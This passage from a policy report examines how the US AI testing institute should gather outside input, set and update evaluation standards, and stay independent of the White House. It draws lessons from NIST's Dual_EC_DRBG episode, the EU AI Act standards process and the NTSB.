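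NIST kept the method until September 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Within days NIST recommended against using the method, and later withdrew it. By then, more than 50 products or components that had passed NIST's validation program included it. To pass, products had to support the NSA's original P and Q, although the guideline also gave a way to generate safer ones. Companies could easily show that they met the standard, even though the method was probably broken.

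*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) includes outside experts' individual reports on the failure. Edward Felten of Princeton thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw no clear sign of a deliberate attempt by either the NSA or NIST. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, called NIST negligent but couldn't tell whether it had been complicit.

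The experts agreed more closely on why NIST approved the algorithm. According to Felten, NIST had no experts in elliptic curves at the time and its employees were short of time, so they deferred to the NSA. Preneel's report adds that when NIST staff asked in 2004 where P and Q had come from, they were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. NIST also kept poor records of the warnings it received and how it dealt with them. A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked whether there was a trapdoor, when it should have asked whether to include a method that could have one.

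The committee concluded that NIST could take the NSA's advice but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. It urged NIST to hire more technical staff, draw on more outside experts and review its legal duty to consult the NSA. It didn't recommend avoiding the NSA altogether, and the agency's work on an earlier encryption standard in the 1970s supports that decision. The NSA's changes protected the standard against an attack that academics discovered only years later, although the agency also pushed for a shorter key, which made the standard weaker.

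AI companies now have a similar mixture of expertise and self-interest, and AI tests are harder to check than encryption. A mathematician can study a published algorithm at home, but an outsider often needs access to the model and a lot of computing power to tell whether a test misses a dangerous ability. NIST would therefore need more independent expertise to judge advice about AI than it needed for Dual_EC_DRBG.

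### Europe's standards for the AI Act

The European Union has tried to use broad outside input to write AI standards with legal force. Its AI Act sets general requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring or education, and leaves much of the detail to private standards bodies. If a company follows one of these "harmonised standards", regulators must presume that it meets the matching part of the law. Following a NIST guideline doesn't give a company this protection.

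The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for these standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline that August, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated in October 2026). In October 2025 they decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They hoped to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

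By late October 2026 they had published one, on how AI providers should manage quality, and the rest were still in development. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard also has to pass a review by the Commission and appear in the EU's Official Journal before it gives companies any legal protection.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as machinery to August 2028, giving the missing standards as one reason. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the postponement only gives the EU more time and leaves the Act's excessive demands in place. Firms can't yet tell whether most of the standards will be workable, because they don't have the final texts.

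Wide participation is only part of the explanation. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, also blames the complexity of the task, the standards bodies' limited resources, a tight timetable and requirements that no existing international standard covered. The committee, JTC 21, had to agree on how to protect fundamental rights as well as on engineering. An American standard for testing a model's hacking skill should be easier to agree on, because it wouldn't have to define fairness. But if the institute's work ever became a condition for selling a model, companies would have similar reasons to dispute its wording.

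### Who takes part, and what it costs

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 apparent members, mostly through LinkedIn. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies. The table also gives the group's figures for three national committees that contribute to the European work, and results from an older study it cites on international standards.

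| Committee | Business | Universities and research | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 (143 people identified) | 55%, including consultancies | 16%, including think tanks | 9% |
| France's AI committee | More than half | 18% | 4% |
| Britain's AI committee (89 members) | More than half | About 20% | 2% |
| Netherlands' AI committee (52 members) | 58% | — | — |
| ISO standards in general, 2004 | About half, including consultancies | Under 10% | 3% |

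The JTC 21 figures are rough. The Commission says more than 200 experts take part, so the sample misses many of them. Consultants may be overrepresented because they have an obvious commercial reason to advertise their membership online, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in who reports it. The national figures, which come from published lists, are more reliable and show a similar pattern.

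Headcounts also understate the advantage of people who can work on standards full time. An official on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work closely and at most five wrote the text. Participants usually pay a fee to join a national body and cover their own travel and hotels. The European trade union confederation's representative described keeping up with the work as a full-time job. Someone at a nonprofit said it took nine months to get access to the documents.

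Most of the experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society, including the time it takes.

### Do large firms steer the result?

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that multinationals can influence European standards through several national delegations at once. A multinational can join the national committee of every country where it has an office, and the national delegations vote on the European drafts. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same manager. According to the group, Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a delegation's leader must present the committee's agreed position.

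The clearest evidence concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on how organizations manage AI. An expert who worked on both committees said large American technology companies pushed for Europe to adopt it, which would have saved them from following two sets of rules. However, the standard covers organizations, while the AI Act regulates products. The Commission also objected that the standard treats "risk" as risk to the organization, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the standard, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own profits.

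The companies didn't fully get their way, because JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where European law required. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year, but the quality management standard was still the first to be finished. So large firms can slow the process and influence where drafting starts, but a determined committee can resist them. The headcount doesn't show American dominance either. Nearly a quarter of the 54 company representatives, about 13 people, worked for US corporations, and civil society had the same number of representatives.

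The companies' defenders reply that only the companies know what can be built and tested. The Commission called industry's majority a "functional feature" of highly technical standards, and said societal groups were better represented than in other areas of product safety. This defense has a lot of merit, because a committee without engineers could easily require a test that no laboratory can run, or a safeguard that makes a model useless for ordinary customers.

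But knowing what is feasible doesn't qualify a company to decide how much risk the public should accept. Engineers at a developer can explain what it would take to halve the number of successful attacks on an AI agent, but the developer has a financial interest in whether the remaining attacks are judged tolerable. Companies should be heavily involved in designing tests, while people with no stake in the result should set the pass marks.

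The EU tried something like this for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary code of practice, with more than 1,000 participants, instead of requesting standards. They finished it in July 2025, after about ten months. Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group accused the largest developers of getting privileged access, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Independent experts can evidently work faster than a standards committee, but they still have to decide whom to listen to. The code also doesn't give developers the legal protection that a harmonised standard would.

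### Paid places, published answers and government experts

The simplest way to involve more academics and charities in setting standards is to pay them. The EU already funds four organizations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. These organizations have no vote, and Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the money is often not enough. In *Standards development for the EU AI Act*, White and Larsson (2025) say they think academics should take part much more, and note that their university in Sweden supports its employees' membership of the national AI committee.

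Half of an expert's time plus travel might cost roughly $100,000 a year. Supporting ten experts this way would cost $1 million, a tenth of the institute's maximum possible funding for FY2026. That is too much to take from a testing budget of this size, so Congress or a research funder would have to pay separately. Funding a few people for several years would be better than funding many for one meeting each, because newcomers need months to learn the procedures. The funder should also publish who gets the money and why.

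Publishing answers to comments takes less work. In his report to the Visiting Committee, Lipner suggested that NIST track objections the way software companies track bugs, and resolve every one before issuing a standard. If NIST had done this with Dual_EC_DRBG, someone would have had to explain in writing why a possible trapdoor was acceptable, and outsiders could have challenged the explanation years before Snowden's disclosures.

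Answering public comments is manageable work. Answering all 2,500 comments on the Cybersecurity Framework at 15 minutes each would have taken one person about 16 weeks, and NIST could group the many comments that make the same point. It already does part of this work. For the framework's second major revision, NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Cybersecurity RFI* (2022) identified the responses' specific recommendations and main themes. However, a summary of themes doesn't tell a commenter why NIST rejected a particular suggestion, and staff can still respond to an awkward suggestion with only the word "noted".

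It would also help to disclose whom participants represent. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal each other's names or employers, and consultants don't have to name the clients who pay them. The EU's ombudsman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, opened an inquiry after a complaint that large technology companies prevailed in JTC 21. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). American officials could ask everyone who helps draft an AI standard to declare their employer and any client with an interest in it. This would cost almost nothing and would show when several participants represent the same company.

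Outsiders had correctly warned NIST about Dual_EC_DRBG, so paid places and published answers would not have been enough to stop it. NIST needed someone who knew enough to see that the warning was serious and had the standing to overrule the NSA. More government experts are therefore the most important remedy for security, though they are also the hardest to get. Vint Cerf of Google told the review that NIST would almost certainly have to hire more cryptographers and mathematicians. Lipner supported bringing in visiting experts, but only to supplement a strong permanent staff.

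NIST doesn't need many experts of its own. One respected specialist in elliptic curves might have been enough to get the method removed or repaired. For AI, the institute would need at least one or two people in each field where it relies on outside advice, such as biology or agent security, with time to rerun a company's tests as well as read its comments.

### Keeping a standard current

Gathering outside input takes time, and developers release new frontier models every few months. Preneel warned in 2014 that security standards become weaker as computers and attacks improve, so each one needs regular reviews and an emergency procedure for withdrawing it. AI tests become outdated even faster. The institute replaced half the benchmarks it used on Chinese models in less than five months.

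NIST called the Cybersecurity Framework a "living document" and has revised it twice, in April 2018 and February 2024. The first revision was modest, but NIST held workshops with over 1,200 attendees, took comments on two drafts, and needed 15 months to get from the first draft to the final text. A list of AI benchmarks produced on that schedule would be out of date before it was final.

Dates are still useful because they let a buyer and a seller know exactly which rules apply to a contract, but different parts of a standard should be revised at different speeds. The main text could explain how to plan, run and report an evaluation, and change every few years after full public comment. The tests could sit in an annex that a small technical group updates every few months. Each test should expire automatically unless the group renews it, so that a bad one lapses without anyone having to argue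 for its removal. Dual_EC_DRBG was not withdrawn until about eight years after experts first saw the danger, partly because withdrawing it required a decision.

Lawmakers and contract writers would need to choose carefully which version to cite. If a law cites the March 2027 version, companies may have to keep passing a test after it has become useless. If it cites "the latest version", the technical group can change companies' legal duties without a vote in Congress. A contract can avoid the problem by fixing one version at signing and requiring a new test when the supplier changes the model.

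A shared test method can outlast the tasks it uses. Testers could agree on how many attempts a model gets, how much computing it may use and whether its safeguards are on, then replace the tasks as models improve. Keeping some old tasks in each new set would let them compare new results with earlier ones, as exam boards do.

Open competition is one way to find good methods. NIST chose today's main encryption standard, AES, by inviting proposals from around the world and letting cryptographers attack them in public. Preneel and Lipner both praised the process. NIST could, for example, invite competing tests of how easily AI agents can be hijacked, and reward people who find ways to cheat on them.

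An encryption method should be safe even if everyone knows how it works, but an AI test loses much of its value once developers can train on the questions. Lipner's rule that standards should have no secret components therefore can't fully apply to AI tests. The best compromise is probably to publish the method and some sample questions, and let several independent groups, including some with no ties to the developers, inspect the rest in confidence.

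A standard can also be performance-based, meaning it specifies a result and leaves the method to the company. For example, it could require that fewer than 1% of attempts to hijack an agent succeed, rather than require a particular filter. Federal policy generally favors this approach where it is practical. The company can switch to a better defense without waiting for a committee, and a firm that follows the prescribed steps still fails if its agent is easy to hijack. JTC 21's chair told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome.

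Proving the result is difficult. If an agent's true failure rate is 1%, the chance that it survives n independent attempts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 attempts. A company could therefore show with 95% confidence that its agent meets the 1% limit if the agent survives 299 attempts in a row. For a limit of 0.1%, the agent would need to survive about 3,000. Software can make that many attempts cheaply, but human experts can't, so a strict limit could become too expensive for small firms.

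Even 3,000 failed attacks are little evidence that a system can resist a new kind of attack. A real attacker looks for a method that works and uses it repeatedly, rather than picking methods at random. The requirement would have to specify a dated set of attacks, with regular additions from researchers who are trying to break the latest models. To keep costs down, a startup that builds on a larger company's model could rely on that company's test results for the model and test only what it has added. The startup would still have to test the whole product for hijacking, because a safe model can become unsafe when someone connects it to a customer's email.

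## Who should direct the institute and decide what it publishes

Formally, the head of the institute answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the Commerce Secretary. Arvind Raman has been both head of the institute and director of NIST since July 2026. In 2026 White House officials seem to have gained a large say over who leads the institute and what it publishes, though most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

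### How control shifted in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the institute and dropped him within days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a similar account from The Hill. The department did not give Burns's time at Anthropic as the reason.

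At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the institute, according to an unnamed senior Commerce official who spoke to the news site The Information. The two were Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Reuters relayed the account in October. If it is true, the Secretary in charge of the institute had asked for help, and the White House didn't simply seize control.

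The institute stopped publishing in June, a week after Trump signed the order on testing frontier models. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials including Cairncross had told the institute to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, some officials also thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied on the record only that Trump's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort".

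The institute published assessments of two Chinese models in July despite the pause. As far as outsiders can tell, the pause mainly ended the prospect of reports on American models.

On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months, and that Raman would be acting director while still running NIST. It gave no reason for the resignation. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a department official told reporters everyone had understood Fall's post to be temporary. Representative Khanna's letter cited reports that the White House had forced him out. Both accounts could be true. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the institute still didn't have one on 8 November.

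ABC News, which carried an Associated Press investigation that day, dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August. At least one senator had asked earlier. On 26 June, Senator Budd's office sent a letter asking for the institute's research to be published "to the extent possible". Budd addressed it to Kratsios and Cairncross and copied in Lutnick. He evidently thought that the decision lay with the White House, and his letter is some of the best public evidence of who was in charge.

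The secrecy soon extended to the rules for testing. The White House finished its voluntary framework in August but had not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, and reached an agreement with the government in September. But Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The institute has a part in the framework, so outsiders can't see the rules for some of its most important work.

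In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that includes Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 12 October Reuters reported a plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

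The November investigation also reported that the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It relied on two former officials, who stayed anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute and instead pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisory council.

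Fall's resignation, the vacancy and the unpublished framework are on the record. The reports of an order to stop publishing and a new reporting line come only from unnamed sources. Those sources are fairly convincing, because they include people from both the Commerce Department and the White House, who would have different reasons to talk, and their accounts are consistent.

### The case for White House direction

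The White House already makes the big decisions about frontier models, and testers are more useful if they are close to whoever decides. In June the government restricted Claude Fable 5. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal, interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, called it the first known case of the government in effect telling a leading AI company to shut off its models. Transformer lists the people who fought over the restrictions, including Bessent, former AI adviser David Sacks and the White House chief of staff. The institute's head was not a major figure among them. If his office had been nearby, he could have told them the same afternoon how serious the jailbreak was.

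Coordination is another good reason. Under the June order, the NSA and two other agencies design the classified hacking tests. A NIST director has no power to make any of them share results or stop duplicating the institute's work. Cairncross is better placed to settle such disputes. The institute can also be overlooked at NIST. PYMNTS reported that when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, the institute was not named among the agencies developing it.

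Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to the President could bring prominence and perhaps money. There is little sign of the money yet. The administration did ask to more than double the institute's budget, but that was in April, when the White House role was at most just beginning, and the institute had stopped hiring by the end of September. The White House science office could hardly pay for the testing itself, since its budget is only about $8 million a year, less than the institute's.

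The events of June also weaken the argument about speed. The institute's findings were apparently ready in time but had little influence because nobody had to consider them, and moving three desks would not change that.

### The case against it

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings to please the technology industry. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a result, but some findings have apparently already been withheld.

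Embarrassment, or worry about helping competitors, may explain the halt at least as well as security does. There can be good security reasons to withhold a report, since a detailed account of how well a model attacks software might help a criminal choose a tool, and a developer needs time to fix what the testers find. But these reasons don't explain the pattern well. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and strip its safeguards, so publishing its hacking scores in July was probably riskier than publishing the scores of an American model that its developer can monitor and withdraw. The same report also included hacking scores for three American models.

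Companies may also become more guarded. The Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The administration later restricted Anthropic's newest models. An Anthropic engineer who knew of a weakness the testers had missed would have good reason to tell a measurement laboratory, but much less reason to tell people who work for the officials who might restrict the model. Anthropic could meet the terms of its agreement without volunteering anything.

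Foreign partners have a similar problem. The American and British institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and tests. British officials could reasonably share less if they thought the US government would publish only the results that suited it.

Most White House staff leave with the President they serve, while most NIST scientists stay. The institute has had three names in three years, but many of its testers kept working through the changes. An institute run from the White House would be more likely to have to start over in January 2029, whoever wins the election.

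Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that an institute can be close to political leaders and still publish its results, at least while those leaders want them published. Transformer notes that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, and that a former AI chief from the country's signals intelligence agency became its interim director in 2025. The institute publishes its results, and developers cite them in their own safety documents. The American institute has no rule to rely on if political leaders don't want its results published.

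### Where the institute could sit

Some lawmakers have considered moving the institute out of NIST or even out of the Commerce Department. According to Transformer's sources, they worry that the department's main mission, economic growth, can conflict with safety. They have discussed the Energy, War and State departments as alternatives.

| Home | Access to secrets | Openness | Hiring | Standing in standards work |
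|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Depends on help from security agencies | A tradition of publishing, but no duty to publish test results | Direct hire and a share of NIST's 15 expert posts | Strongest, because NIST coordinates federal standards work |
| Commerce Secretary's office | Slightly better, with export control officials close by | Up to the Secretary | Loses NIST's expert posts unless Congress replaces them | Weaker, because the Secretary also promotes American business |
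| White House | Very good | Weakest for anything that counts as advice to the President | Small offices that rely on staff on loan | Poor, especially abroad |
| Security agency | Best | Very low at the NSA, higher at the Energy Department | More flexible pay in places, but slow clearances | Poor at the NSA, fair at the Energy Department |
| Independent body | Needs its own secure rooms and agreements with other agencies | Strong if the law requires publication | Whatever powers Congress grants | Good, once it has earned a reputation |

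OpenAI proposed that the director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet member, which would raise the institute's rank without moving it into the White House. But a Secretary is as much a political appointee as a White House adviser. Commerce Secretary Lutnick was in charge throughout 2026, and Burns was still removed and publication was still halted.

Some White House offices would be more open than others. The public can request records from the science office under the Freedom of Information Act, but not from units that only advise the President. Offices covered by the act can still claim exemptions, and a requester may get little, as the Protect Democracy Project did.

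The Energy Department is the most plausible choice among the security agencies. Contractors run its national laboratories, so the laboratories aren't bound by ordinary federal salaries, and they publish a lot of science as well as doing secret weapons work. Transformer also mentions the department's supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The laboratories would be especially well suited to testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but they have much less experience of getting hundreds of companies to agree on a standard. The NSA would be a worse choice for standards, since many cryptographers still remember its part in the Dual_EC_DRBG affair.

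An independent agency would be the most protected on paper, but it would need its own lawyers, personnel office and purchasing staff. For an office of perhaps 20 to 50 people, those would take up a large share of the budget. A very small agency is also easy to close. The administration's FY2026 budget proposed eliminating the Chemical Safety Board, an independent body that investigates industrial accidents on about $14 million a year.

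For now, the institute probably belongs at NIST, which has the best standing with companies and standards bodies. To fix the coordination problem, the institute could lend one or two people to Cairncross's office to deliver results and bring back questions. Moving three senior officials is far more than the problem requires, especially when the whole staff may be as small as 20.

### How the law protects other bodies

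The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents, is an example of a legally independent agency. Congress created it inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and separated it completely in 1975. The department oversees air safety, so the board sometimes has to criticize the department.

The President appoints the board's five members with the Senate's consent. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the President may remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

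That protection has become doubtful. Trump dismissed one of the members, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. Later that month the Supreme Court allowed Trump to keep members of two other agencies with similar protection out of their jobs while they sued. A fixed term would still make dismissing the institute's director more embarrassing, but Congress shouldn't count on it to prevent a dismissal.

Other parts of the NTSB's law don't depend on any one person keeping a job:

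- **Publication.** The board must report on each accident it investigates and make the report public. It has to protect trade secrets, but it can release one when public health or safety requires it, normally after the company has had a chance to comment.
- **Budget.** When the board sends a budget request to the White House, it must send Congress a copy at the same time. No other agency may require it to submit its testimony to Congress for approval first.
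- **Replies.** When the board makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary has 90 days to reply in writing, and must give reasons for any refusal.

The duty to reply would probably help the institute most. In June, it would have required whoever restricted Fable 5 to read the institute's findings and explain any disagreement, though the President's advisers could still have overruled the testers.

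A duty to publish can remain effective after an agency loses its director. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. The bureau still had a public calendar of release dates, so a missing report would have been obvious. But people outside the government don't know which evaluations the institute has finished, so they can't tell when one is missing.

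A serious objection to copying the NTSB is that some developers might stop sharing unreleased models if every test led to a public report. NTSB investigators have a legal right to examine a wrecked plane, but the institute sees an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The rule would have to allow for this, for example by having the institute publish a summary 60 days after a model's release, leave out details that would help an attacker, and give the developer time to fix flaws and comment. Companies have voluntarily accepted publication by the British institute, so they would probably accept this too.

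### What the pending bills would change

The bills in Congress deal more with the institute's place in government than with its independence. The Cantwell-Young bill in the Senate would put the center inside NIST under the NIST director. Lieu's bill in the House would make the NIST director, or someone the director picks, the head of the center, which is close to the arrangement since July. Either bill would make the formal chain of command clear, but the White House could still remove the NIST director, who is also a presidential appointee, or informally tell the director what to do.

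Neither bill's section on the center requires it to publish the results of its tests. The Senate bill would have the center publish tools and methods for protecting AI systems. It would also allow the NIST director to release combined, anonymous information "as the Director considers appropriate", so a director under pressure could choose to release none of that information.

The Senate bill would also let a company decide which of its material is confidential, and only the company and the center could then see it. This would reassure developers. Read literally, it would also keep the material from the White House and the NSA, which may be more than the sponsors intended and would make joint work with the security agencies difficult. The public could also learn less, because a company could mark almost anything confidential. The NTSB's rule is better because it gives the company a hearing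 but not the final decision.

Lieu's bill has stronger safeguards. Besides its confidential channel for reporting breaches of scientific integrity, it would bar federal, state and local agencies from regulating a company using information the company gave the center. That would make companies less afraid to be candid, although officials could argue that an export control imposed on national security grounds isn't the kind of regulation the bill covers. The section would expire after six years.

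The bill that the House Science Committee approved in June would keep the center in NIST for now and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, according to Roll Call. It also calls for a study of whether to move the center to another Commerce office or make it a separate agency within the department, Transformer reports. The broader Obernolte-Trahan draft would move the center out of NIST without first requiring a study, but leave it in the Commerce Department. The center would also license and oversee the private auditors of AI models. An office that can withdraw an auditor's license has much more power over the industry than one that runs voluntary tests, so protection from political pressure would matter more.

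### Whether money alone would help

More money would improve the institute's work even without new protection. Developers would still get private reports of flaws in their models, and security agencies would get better tests. If the White House is determined to restrict models, it should at least base the restrictions on good evidence, and $28 million is a small amount to spend on keeping the President well informed.

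The public would see only the evaluations that officials chose to release, and a larger budget would give officials more to choose from. An administration with ten sound evaluations could publish the two that embarrass a company it dislikes and keep the other eight secret. Even if every published number were correct, buyers would get a misleading picture of which models are safe. An institute with too little money to test most models is less useful but also harder to misuse in this way.

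Who decides what the institute publishes affects the administration's own request, which includes $5 million for research and published evaluations of frontier models. If the halt on publishing continues, Congress will have paid for evaluations that nobody outside the government can read.

Congress could adopt the easiest protections through an appropriations act, without a new agency or an authorization. The act could require the institute to list every quarter which models it has tested and when, and to send the full results to the committees in confidence. It could also hold back part of the increase until the institute publishes its overdue reports or explains in writing why it can't. Congress should put these conditions in the act itself, not only in the explanatory statement. Such conditions usually last only a year and would have to be renewed, but they could start with the law that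 replaces the current stopgap.
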